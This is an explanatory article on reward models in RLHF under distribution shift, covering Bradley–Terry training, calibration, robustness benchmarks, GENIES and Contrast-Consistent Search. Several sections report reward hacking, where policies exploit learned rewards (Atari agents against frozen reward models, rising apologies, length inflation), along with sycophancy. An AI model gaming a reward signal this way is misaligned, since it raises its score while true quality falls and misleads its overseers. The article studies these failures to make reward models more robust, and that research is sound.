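# Reward models under distribution shift, and the unsupervised objectives proposed to make them robust

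## What a reward model is and why its inputs change

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judges in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a modest sample of responses, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then use its scores to train the language model. This saves much human labour. In an early application to language, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model on two million of its own responses but asked people for at most 60,000 comparisons. Developers also use reward models after training, in best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest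 score.

All of this depends on the reward model accurately scoring responses that are often unlike the ones it learned from. Some of the difference comes from bad luck or neglect, and some comes from the training procedure, which changes the responses.

### Training from human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, and later work has largely kept the same order of steps. The researchers first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on about 13,000 prompts, using demonstration answers written by hired labellers. The fine-tuned model was the starting policy. The policy is the language model that writes the responses and that later training pushes towards higher scores.

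Next, the policy wrote several responses to the same prompt, and a labeller ranked them to produce preference data. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, across 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which is better. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels contain a good deal of noise.

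To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the fine-tuned language model, removed the layer that produces words, and trained the network to output a single number. (The pretrained model from which a reward model starts is its backbone.) A labeller's choice has to become a training signal for that number, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, then

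P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A about 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice, which is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, and a label changes the scores more when the model assigned it a lower probability.

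The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have given the same 0.73, so a single score means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also covers only the pairs in the dataset. The network still scores responses unlike any in those pairs, but those scores have not been checked against any label.

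The last step trains the policy. The policy writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels. The quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the second term. The logarithm, averaged over responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A response that the policy now writes ten times as often as it used to incurs a penalty of 2.3β. Concern about changing inputs was part of the method from early on, since one reason Ziegler and colleagues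 gave for the KL penalty was that it keeps the policy from straying too far from the range where the reward model is valid.

### Three ways the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. Inputs similar to the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. For a reward model, the shift can take three forms.

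The simplest change in a reward model's inputs comes from new prompts, when users ask for things that the preference data did not cover. The prompts differed even within OpenAI's project, where some of the comparison prompts came from labellers but all the prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers.

Responses can change while the prompts stay the same, for instance when another language model writes them or they are in another language. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of changed prompts and changed responses by translating only the prompts, only the responses, or both. They found that unfamiliar responses lowered the reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did.

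Either of these can affect a reward model even if nothing is trained against it. Policy-induced shift occurs because training pushes the policy towards responses with higher scores. It follows from the objective above, so it occurs even when the data are carefully collected. The objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal policy's probabilities are the starting probability of each response multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled to sum to one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this "exponential tilting" as the formal description of policy-induced shift. If the starting policy wrote the two responses with scores 1.2 and 0.2 equally often, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1.

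For a fixed set of prompts, training can raise a policy's average score only by changing the distribution of its responses, which are the reward model's inputs. The multiplier depends only on the score, so a response that the reward model overrates gains as much probability as one that deserves the same score. The shift therefore favours overrated responses over underrated ones, which a random shift would not do.

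*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves an upper limit on the reward model's average error on the policy's responses. The limit is the model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by the square root of the average squared probability ratio between the two distributions. This multiplier grows as the distributions move further apart, and it is no larger than the product of one term for the prompts and another for the policy.

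Suppose a reward model is right about everything except one kind of answer, which makes up 1% of the training distribution and which it overrates by a full point. Its root-mean-square error on that distribution is only 0.1. If the policy comes to write that kind of answer half the time, the factor is about 5, so the limit on the average error is about 0.5. The actual average error is also 0.5. The limit is a worst case. If the policy had instead stopped writing that kind of answer, the average error would have fallen.

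More data of the same kind does not fully solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considered what happens with unlimited preference pairs, all drawn from the starting policy. Fitting the reward model then finds the weights that best approximate human preferences on that policy's responses. After the first update, the policy produces somewhat different responses, for which different weights would generally be best. This argument assumes that no weights reproduce human preferences exactly, because an exact match would hold for every policy. That seems a safe assumption, given how complex human judgement is.

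The changes are easy to see in practice. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, point to a common chatbot training setup in which reinforcement learning more than doubled the average response length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had learned to score apologies highly, the policy apologised more and more, and training collapsed.

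### Overoptimisation

The apology case is an example of overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, which means training or selecting so hard on a reward model's score that the score rises while true quality falls. People still cite an early demonstration from video games, where the true score is known.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the game score. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of play less than two seconds long, using the same Bradley–Terry loss. In most runs, a program compared the clips using the true score. Normally the reward model kept receiving new comparisons as the agent improved, but for one test they froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch for 50 million steps.

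Training a new agent from scratch on a frozen reward model did not help significantly in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agent did much worse. Its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reprinted the result and called this kind of failure possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach. The frozen reward models came from successful runs, but they had learned from one agent's play, and the new agent reached situations that no comparison had covered. When labelling continued during training, the annotator could mark down each new exploit as it appeared, and Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped.

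There is no true score for the quality of a text, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised against a proxy, its score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

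Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where the constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles the value of d at which the gold score starts to fall. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

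If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for lucky noise, but the gold score would still rise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to responses leaving the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately. Their setup also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want, since the gold model is right by definition.

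They found that a KL penalty, which is part of the standard recipe, did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop sooner, much as ending training early would have. They warned that this might depend on their settings.

The same rise and fall occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation.

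Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons closely fitted the predicted dependence on M, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. The theory treats the quality of each response as independent of every other, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models do generalise, whether well or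 badly, and the proposed remedies try to improve how well they do so under shift.

### Supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised training

All the training described so far is supervised, meaning that each example in the loss has a label indicating which response is better. The label can come from a person, a gold reward model, or a program that reads a game score.

Semi-supervised training combines a labelled set with unlabelled prompts or responses. This is appealing under policy-induced shift because the policy can generate unlabelled responses from the new distribution with almost no effort. Ibarz and colleagues had already tried semi-supervised training of the reward model and reported no significant improvement. Unsupervised training uses neither preference labels nor correctness labels.

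Authors do not always use the words this way, and some methods called "unsupervised" add unlabelled data to a labelled set. Lang and colleagues describe their framework as unsupervised, but its loss still uses 10,000 labelled preference pairs. The framework also uses the policy's responses to 20,000 unlabelled instructions. One version does this through a loss term that encourages the network's representations of two responses to the same prompt to share information. That term is an unsupervised objective because computing it takes no labels, but the method as a whole is semi-supervised.

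Other methods use no preference labels and get their training signal from raw text or a language model's own judgements. Such a method has replaced the labels if it matches a supervised baseline, whereas a semi-supervised method that beats the baseline has made better use of labels that both had. A label-free method can still rely on human preferences unnoticed if the developers of its backbone had already tuned it on them.

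## How accuracy and confidence change on shifted prompts and responses

On unfamiliar inputs, a reward model may pick the worse response more often, and it may do so without becoming less confident. This matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of the score gap, so a wide gap in favor of the worse response changes the policy much more than a narrow one.

### Translated summaries

LeVine and colleagues published an early baseline study of both problems. They tested one reward model, which the OpenAssistant project had built on a small language model called DeBERTa. The test data came from Summarize From Feedback, a dataset in which each prompt is a text and the two responses are summaries of it. The reward model was trained on English data of this kind, so English pairs counted as in-distribution. They used machine translation to make shifted versions in French, German and Spanish,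 and averaged the results across the three languages.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Before translation, the model's accuracy was 22.3 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Translating the summaries removed 6.6 of those points, or about 30%, while translating only the prompts removed 2. Results were similar across the three languages. With translated summaries and English prompts, accuracy ranged from 65.2% in German to 66.4% in Spanish.

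### Calibration error

A reward model's confidence in a pair is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring response. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the confidence is 73%. A calibrated model is right on 73% of the pairs where its confidence is 73%, on 90% of those where it is 90%, and so on. Calibration error is the average gap between the two. LeVine and colleagues sorted the test pairs by confidence into ten bins of equal width and computed

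ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · | confₘ − accₘ |.

In the formula for expected calibration error (ECE), nₘ is the number of pairs in bin m, n is the total number of pairs, confₘ is the average confidence in the bin, and accₘ is the share of its pairs that the model ranked correctly. For example, if one bin has 60 pairs with 95% average confidence and 80% accuracy, and the only other bin has 40 pairs with 65% average confidence and 60% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

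The DeBERTa model was poorly calibrated even on English, with a calibration error of 14.5%. Translated summaries raised the error to 20%, which LeVine and colleagues attributed to overconfidence. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error. Average confidence was then about 87% on English pairs and 86% with translated summaries, so it barely changed while accuracy fell by 6.6 points. On the same assumption, translated prompts lowered confidence to about 81%, a larger drop than in accuracy, which would explain why calibration improved.

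Translation gives only one size of shift, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words in the English text at random, varying the probability to control the size of the shift. At 25%, a question about whether a relationship "can be fixed" became one about whether it "can be trombidiid". At 75%, little of the original sentence remained.

Accuracy fell as the damage to the summaries grew, but calibration error first rose and then dropped below its level on clean text. Accuracy fell faster than confidence under mild damage, but under heavy damage confidence also fell sharply and the gap closed. A likely reason is that the network can barely distinguish two scrambled summaries, so it gives them similar scores and the formula returns a confidence close to 50%. Accuracy is then close to 50% as well. This low calibration error is not evidence of robustness, because a useless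 model that assigned 50% to every pair would also have almost none on a balanced test set. Mild damage is the dangerous case because the text still looks like ordinary writing, and the responses of a policy in training are probably closer to that end. The translation results resembled those at a word-change probability of about 15%.

Damaging the prompts lowered accuracy and confidence much less than damaging the responses. Even when the prompts were entirely random words, both fell less than LeVine and colleagues had expected. This suggests that the model scored the summaries largely without using the text they summarised.

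In the word-change experiment, the human label records which of the two original summaries was better, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether this still holds after most of the words have changed. Some of the measured loss of accuracy may therefore come from labels that no longer apply. The researchers also do not claim that random word changes represent any real shift. The study covers one small model, one task and three languages closely related to English, so the ordering of its results is more useful than the exact numbers.

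*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also found overconfidence in process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Their scores should equal the probability that a language model will reach the right answer from that step, but the uncorrected scores were consistently too high. The errors were larger when a weaker language model was solving the problem, because the reward model gives the same estimate whichever model finishes the solution. Existing recalibration methods did poorly on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, which were outside the data used for recalibration. Fine-tuning the reward models brought the average error close to zero, including on the AIME problems.

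Part of the difficulty is that a narrow gap between two scores can mean either that two familiar responses are about equally good or that the training data contained nothing like either of them. Some developers therefore train a reward model to produce a range as well as a score. Most commonly, they train several scoring heads or several whole models, take the average as the score, and use the spread as the uncertainty. If the ranges for two responses overlap, the system treats the preference as doubtful. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several such methods and finds that the size of the backbone and the choice of starting model matter more than the choice of method. Most earlier work started from generic pretrained models, and would probably have had better results with models already tuned for reward modelling.

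Calibration error can also be low because opposite mistakes cancel out. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) illustrates this with weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain in two seasons, and it rains on 20% of those days in one and 40% in the other, the forecasts are right on average but wrong in each season. Similarly, a reward model could have a low calibration error on a mixture of familiar and new prompts despite being underconfident on the familiar ones and overconfident on the new ones.

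### Detecting shifted inputs with the energy score

If a reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, it would help to know when an input is unfamiliar. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect this from the scores alone, since users of a reward model often have no access to its training data or its internal workings. They adapted the energy score, a method from research on classifiers. For a prompt x with responses A and B,

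E = −log( e^(r(x, A)) + e^(r(x, B)) ).

High energy should indicate an unfamiliar input. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give an energy of −1.5 and a confidence of 73%. Lowering both scores by 2 raises the energy to 0.5 but leaves the confidence at 73%, because the gap between the scores is the same. In a classifier, each output is higher when the input more closely resembles the training examples of one class, so low outputs for every class suggest that the input resembles none of them.

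The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input has a higher energy than a randomly chosen unshifted one. Guessing gives 50%. The energy score reached 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated summaries and 77% when both were translated. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the detector misclassified between 60% and 72% of the other. These results are weak for a change as obvious as a switch from English to French, although the energy score did better than plain confidence in the tests with random word changes.

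The formula suggests why. A reward model's output is meant to track quality, so two bad but familiar responses also have high energy. Policy-induced shift worsens the problem because it favours responses with high scores, which have low energy. The detector would therefore classify the most overrated responses as the most familiar. LeVine and colleagues did not test this case.

### Benchmarks that rewrite the inputs

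Later studies use larger reward models and subtler changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from RewardBench, a widely used test made up of response pairs in which the better one is known. It alters these pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes follow a fixed template, such as adding spaces around punctuation or appending a random web address. Others imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, speech-recognition mistakes and paraphrases by a language model. A third group contains changes specific to one subject, such as renaming the variables in a computer program.

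Ten of the top reward models on RewardBench, with between 3 billion and about 70 billion parameters, all lost accuracy when the prompts and responses were changed. In many cases accuracy fell below the 50% that guessing would give, and the larger models lost about as much as the smaller ones. The classifier-type model with the highest original accuracy lost its first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

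RewardBench's mathematics pairs are flawed because the correct solution always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong solution always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original score had come from recognising the format.

They also trained their own reward model in the standard way and tested it on each part of the benchmark. On the altered inputs, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% for ordinary conversations, from 86.6% to 65.9% for reasoning, and from 70.6% to 54.1% for conversations with subtle differences, which is close to guessing. These averages include adversarial changes, such as labelling every line of the correct program "bad". Paraphrasing, which is closer to normal use, lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked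 only a small sample by hand, so a few may have changed which response was better.

Accuracy changes only when a reward model's ranking of two responses flips, but the probability it assigns to the better response can shrink long before that. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this probability in *Reward Auditor*, testing 26 reward models with five changes to the prompt and five to the responses. They recorded the drop in probability for each pair of responses and divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. To check whether the result could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the drops many times and counted how often the resulting ratio was at least as large as the original.

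On chat data, translating the responses significantly lowered confidence in 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so in 20. Adding a meaningless web link to the end of the prompt, the most harmful prompt change, did so in 13. LeVine and colleagues' finding that responses matter more than prompts therefore holds for a much wider range of models, at least for changes of this kind. The drops were small in mathematics and code and much larger in chat and safety. Four models showed no significant drop under any of the ten changes to the chat data. This may partly be because their confidence was already low, since a model whose confidence is near 50% on most pairs has little room to drop further.

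Zang and colleagues then trained policies against five of the most stable and five of the least stable reward models. For each reward model, they trained one policy on clean data and another on data with the same kinds of changes mixed in. The less stable the reward model, the worse the policy trained on changed data did against the one trained on clean data, as judged by GPT-5 (rank correlation −0.88). Choosing models from the two ends of a scale tends to strengthen a correlation, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

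All these changes are fixed in advance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a more aggressive test, which takes pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and searches for an edit that reverses the ranking. Some edits add a warning to the better response or an endorsement to the worse one. Others target the words that most influence the score, which are found using the network's gradients. The test measures how easily someone can reverse a ranking, which may differ greatly from how often rankings reverse in ordinary use. The worst case is still relevant because training a policy is also a search for high scores.

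*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds the same problem in models that use images and text to judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. It tests whether their verdicts change when only the wording of the instruction changes. On one measure of inconsistency, where lower is better, GPT-5.1 scored 0.153 when the test replaced words with synonyms, 0.204 when it rearranged the sentence, and 0.300 when it described the goal instead of the action. RR-4B, a dedicated reward model, scored 0.034 on synonyms. Some models were accurate on average but changed their verdicts with the wording, while others gave stable verdicts that were consistently inaccurate.

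### New prompts and unstable training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on new questions rather than rewritten versions of old ones. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from real chatbot conversations that no earlier benchmark had used. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Leading models scored 20 points or more below their results on the original RewardBench.

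Only part of that drop is a failure to generalise. A model that is right on 95% of pairs would pick the best of four about 86% of the time if its errors were independent, so the new format alone could account for nearly half of the 20 points. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose harder subjects. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in their comparison, 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. It also lost confidence significantly under six of Zang and colleagues' ten changes, so ranking first in this table does not imply stability.

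Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. The policies did much worse when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts than the one used for reinforcement learning. They did worse still when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also report in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a paper on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, that prompts from outside the reward model's training data often made reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse. They therefore used only prompts from the reward model's preference data and removed the mathematical ones, for which its scores were less reliable. In early runs that kept the mathematical prompts, the policy's score on the 2025 AIME fell by 2%. They give no figures for how often unfamiliar prompts caused a collapse, so this is an observation from training rather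 than a controlled result.

LeVine and colleagues found that shifted prompts do little harm, but they changed the prompt and kept the same responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses to each new prompt, and policy-induced shift makes responses that the reward model overrates more common.

Wang and colleagues found that larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses from the policy better. They trained four on 82,000 preference pairs, with backbones of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. RewardBench scores rose only from 92.0% for the smallest to 95.2% for the largest, but the models differed more when each was used to train the same policy. The 7-billion-parameter model rewarded longer and longer answers, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. The policy trained against the largest model also scored about 3% higher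 on the 2025 AIME.

With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy peaked at step 350, before training collapsed. Two further measures moved that peak to step 950: averaging the loss over whole responses instead of individual words, and compressing extreme scores into a fixed range. With the 72-billion-parameter model, training was stable without these measures or a KL penalty, although that comparison used a different policy.

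Wu and colleagues had found no such advantage for size. The two results are compatible, because a larger model may be just as error-prone when the answer format is swapped and still give steadier scores to the responses a policy generates. Wang and colleagues did find a difference in sensitivity to style, with their smaller reward models responding more to how a response was written than to its overall quality.

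## What reward models learn in place of the intended standard

A reward model that responds to style may still fit its labels well. In most preference data, the better response also tends to be longer, tidier, more fluent or more agreeable. Several rules, such as preferring the better response or preferring the longer one, therefore rank the training pairs almost equally well and have about the same Bradley–Terry loss. Only pairs on which the rules disagree can show which one the model has learned.

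Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built such pairs on a large scale to study whether a reward model trained on tasks people can check would also correctly judge tasks they can't. Nobody can measure that directly, so they studied shifts between tasks people can check.

### Good transfer and strange failures

Each of the 69 distribution shifts pairs a source dataset for tuning the reward model with a target dataset for testing it. Every example has one response that follows the instruction and one that does not. The main base model was LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

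The shifts fall into two groups. "Extreme" shifts greatly change the topic, difficulty, language or format, for instance from Python programming to US history. "Probing" shifts each test whether the reward model has learned a specific wrong rule. In one, the better response is always shorter in the source data and always longer in the target data.

Reward models often transferred well across the extreme shifts. A model tuned on Python problems was right on 84% of the US history pairs. Results were often worse on the probing shifts. One instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models tuned on ordinary instructions often scored the answer in capitals higher. A model tuned on mathematics was right on only 46% of such pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Reward models also favoured accurate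 answers when the instruction asked for a wrong one, and they favoured common human misconceptions. The models that transferred well across the extreme shifts made these mistakes too, so they had probably not learned to judge answers by whether they followed the instruction.

Raw accuracy can mislead here, because a low score may only mean that the backbone knows little about the subject. Clymer and colleagues therefore defined two other measures:

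elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

S is the accuracy on the target data after tuning on the source data. T is the accuracy after tuning on data like the target, which estimates what the backbone is capable of. Z is the accuracy, without any tuning, of a rule that picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one whose words are more predictable to the backbone.

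For example, a model tuned on Python problems was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. S was 58.8%, T was 93.9% and Z was 40.7%, so elicitation was 63% and differential elicitation was 19%. The low-perplexity rule did worse than guessing on these questions, so guessing would have scored 10% on differential elicitation, which means a positive score can occur without learning.

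The Python model's elicitation on US history was 87%. But LoRA's differential elicitation averaged only 7% across all the extreme shifts, so the low-perplexity rule could have produced most of this transfer without any tuning.

### A preference for predictable text

The tuned model chose the same response as the low-perplexity rule on 70% of the target pairs, but it chose the response that followed the instruction on an average of 66%. If its mistakes had been unrelated to the rule's, the two would have agreed on at most about 66% of pairs, even if the rule had always been right.

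A reward model has no obvious reason to behave like this, since its last layer starts with random values and swapping all the labels in the training data would reverse its choices. The difficulty of the pairs the rule gets wrong does not seem to explain the behavior. When tuned on similar data, the same backbone came close to 100% accuracy on most target datasets, and its accuracy there had almost no correlation with how well it transferred.

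Perplexity might instead be a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the better response in the training data without making it better. There are far more ways to disobey an instruction than to obey it, so obedient responses are often more predictable and therefore have lower perplexity. Choosing the lower-perplexity response was correct on 78% of source pairs for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones, so a model could have learned this rule from those pairs.

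If that had happened, models tuned on data where the rule works well should share more of its mistakes on the target data. Of all the pairs that either the model or the rule got wrong, Clymer and colleagues calculated the share that both got wrong. This share correlated at only 0.2 with the rule's accuracy on the source data. They also tuned models on datasets where the rule is usually wrong. A model that had learned the cue from such data should favour unpredictable responses, and so do badly wherever the rule does well. For these models, the correlation between their accuracy and the rule's disappeared but did not turn negative.

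Both results are evidence against the spurious-cue explanation, but they do not rule it out. Many datasets in the second test were narrow, with the same words recurring in the better responses, so the models may have used those words as an easier cue.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that tuning more easily picks up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable tone. They had only weak evidence for this, but later work has made it more plausible. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading reward models score every item in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The models tended to overvalue common words. One developer had used the same preference data to build reward models on Google's Gemma and on Llama, but on that question the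 Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced this difference to the word probabilities of the pretrained backbones. They then trained their own reward models on the two backbones with the same data and settings. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a similar gap remained between these models and one built on Qwen. The GENIES models were trained on only about 650 examples each, so pretraining probably influenced them much more. However, one-word answers about values are very different from judgments of obedience, so this evidence supports the idea only indirectly.

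In GENIES, larger models transferred better across the extreme shifts but not the probing ones, and they made more of the same mistakes as the low-perplexity rule.

### Comparing tuning methods

Clymer and colleagues built the GENIES benchmark from 15 varied shifts on which standard fine-tuning had transferred poorly, and used it to compare tuning methods. A method that matched the backbone's full capability on all 15 shifts would reach a differential elicitation of about 48%. The table also gives averages over all the extreme shifts and over all the probing shifts, and the accuracy on in-distribution data.

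| Method | 15 benchmark shifts | All extreme shifts | All probing shifts | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 7% | 14% | 86% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 4% | 7% | 9% | 94% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 4% | −20% | 16% | 53% |
| Low-perplexity rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Prompt-tuning | −1% | −6% | 9% | 84% |
| Guessing | −1% | −24% | 8% | 50% |

The best method, Mass Mean Shift, leaves the backbone unchanged. It averages the network's internal activations separately for the better and worse responses in the source data, then subtracts the worse responses' average from the better responses' average to get a direction. For a new pair, it picks the response that lies further along that direction. Its 12% corresponds to an accuracy of very roughly 63%, compared with 55% for LoRA, but it was close to guessing or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts.

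High in-distribution accuracy did not predict good transfer. LoRA had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data, at 94%, so a developer choosing by that measure would have picked it, but it came well behind Mass Mean Shift on the benchmark. Prompt-tuning, which learns a short sequence of extra inputs for a frozen backbone, reached 84% in-distribution but transferred no better than guessing.

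The benchmark exaggerates LoRA's weakness, because it consists of shifts on which this kind of fine-tuning had done badly. Over all the extreme shifts, LoRA and Mass Mean Shift scored the same. Even on the benchmark, nearly all the difference between them comes from two shifts, one testing for a preference for short answers and the other for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). On the other 13, both methods averaged about 10%.

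On the length shift, LoRA scored 0%, Mass Mean Shift 63% and guessing 52%. LoRA's score implies that it chose the shorter response almost every time. Mass Mean Shift avoided that rule, but it beat guessing by only 11 points, so it is unclear whether it learned the intended standard.

The length rule was also unusually hard to correct. For most of the shifts Clymer and colleagues tried, replacing 6 of the 650 source examples with target examples completely changed the model's behaviour. But the model tuned on short answers still misjudged long ones when 10% of its examples contradicted the rule. Its training loss was nearly zero, so it may have memorised the exceptions.

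### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is the only trained method in the table that uses no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to find what a language model represents as true, even when the text it writes is false.

The method starts with a set of yes-no questions and writes each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The language model reads both versions, and CCS records its activations. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from each "No" version, so that the word itself no longer separates them. A small linear classifier, called a probe, then turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true. If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p₋ the probability for the "No" version,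 the loss for one question is

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could also make it small by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises that. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25. The probe's final output is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋, which is 0.85 in the first example.

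The CCS loss does not determine which answer means "true", since a probe that gets everything backwards has the same loss. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so their evaluation used a little label information. They also described a way to settle this without labels. Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels.

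To apply CCS to reward modelling, Clymer and colleagues followed each response with a question asking whether it successfully followed the instruction, then the answer "Yes" or "No". They describe the benchmark result as competitive and the approach as potentially promising, but the other results in the table give little support for this. In-distribution accuracy was only 53%, and CCS scored within 5 points of guessing on 10 of the 15 shifts. Its 4% benchmark result matches LoRA's mainly because LoRA had often learned a wrong rule on these shifts, which can be as bad as learning nothing.

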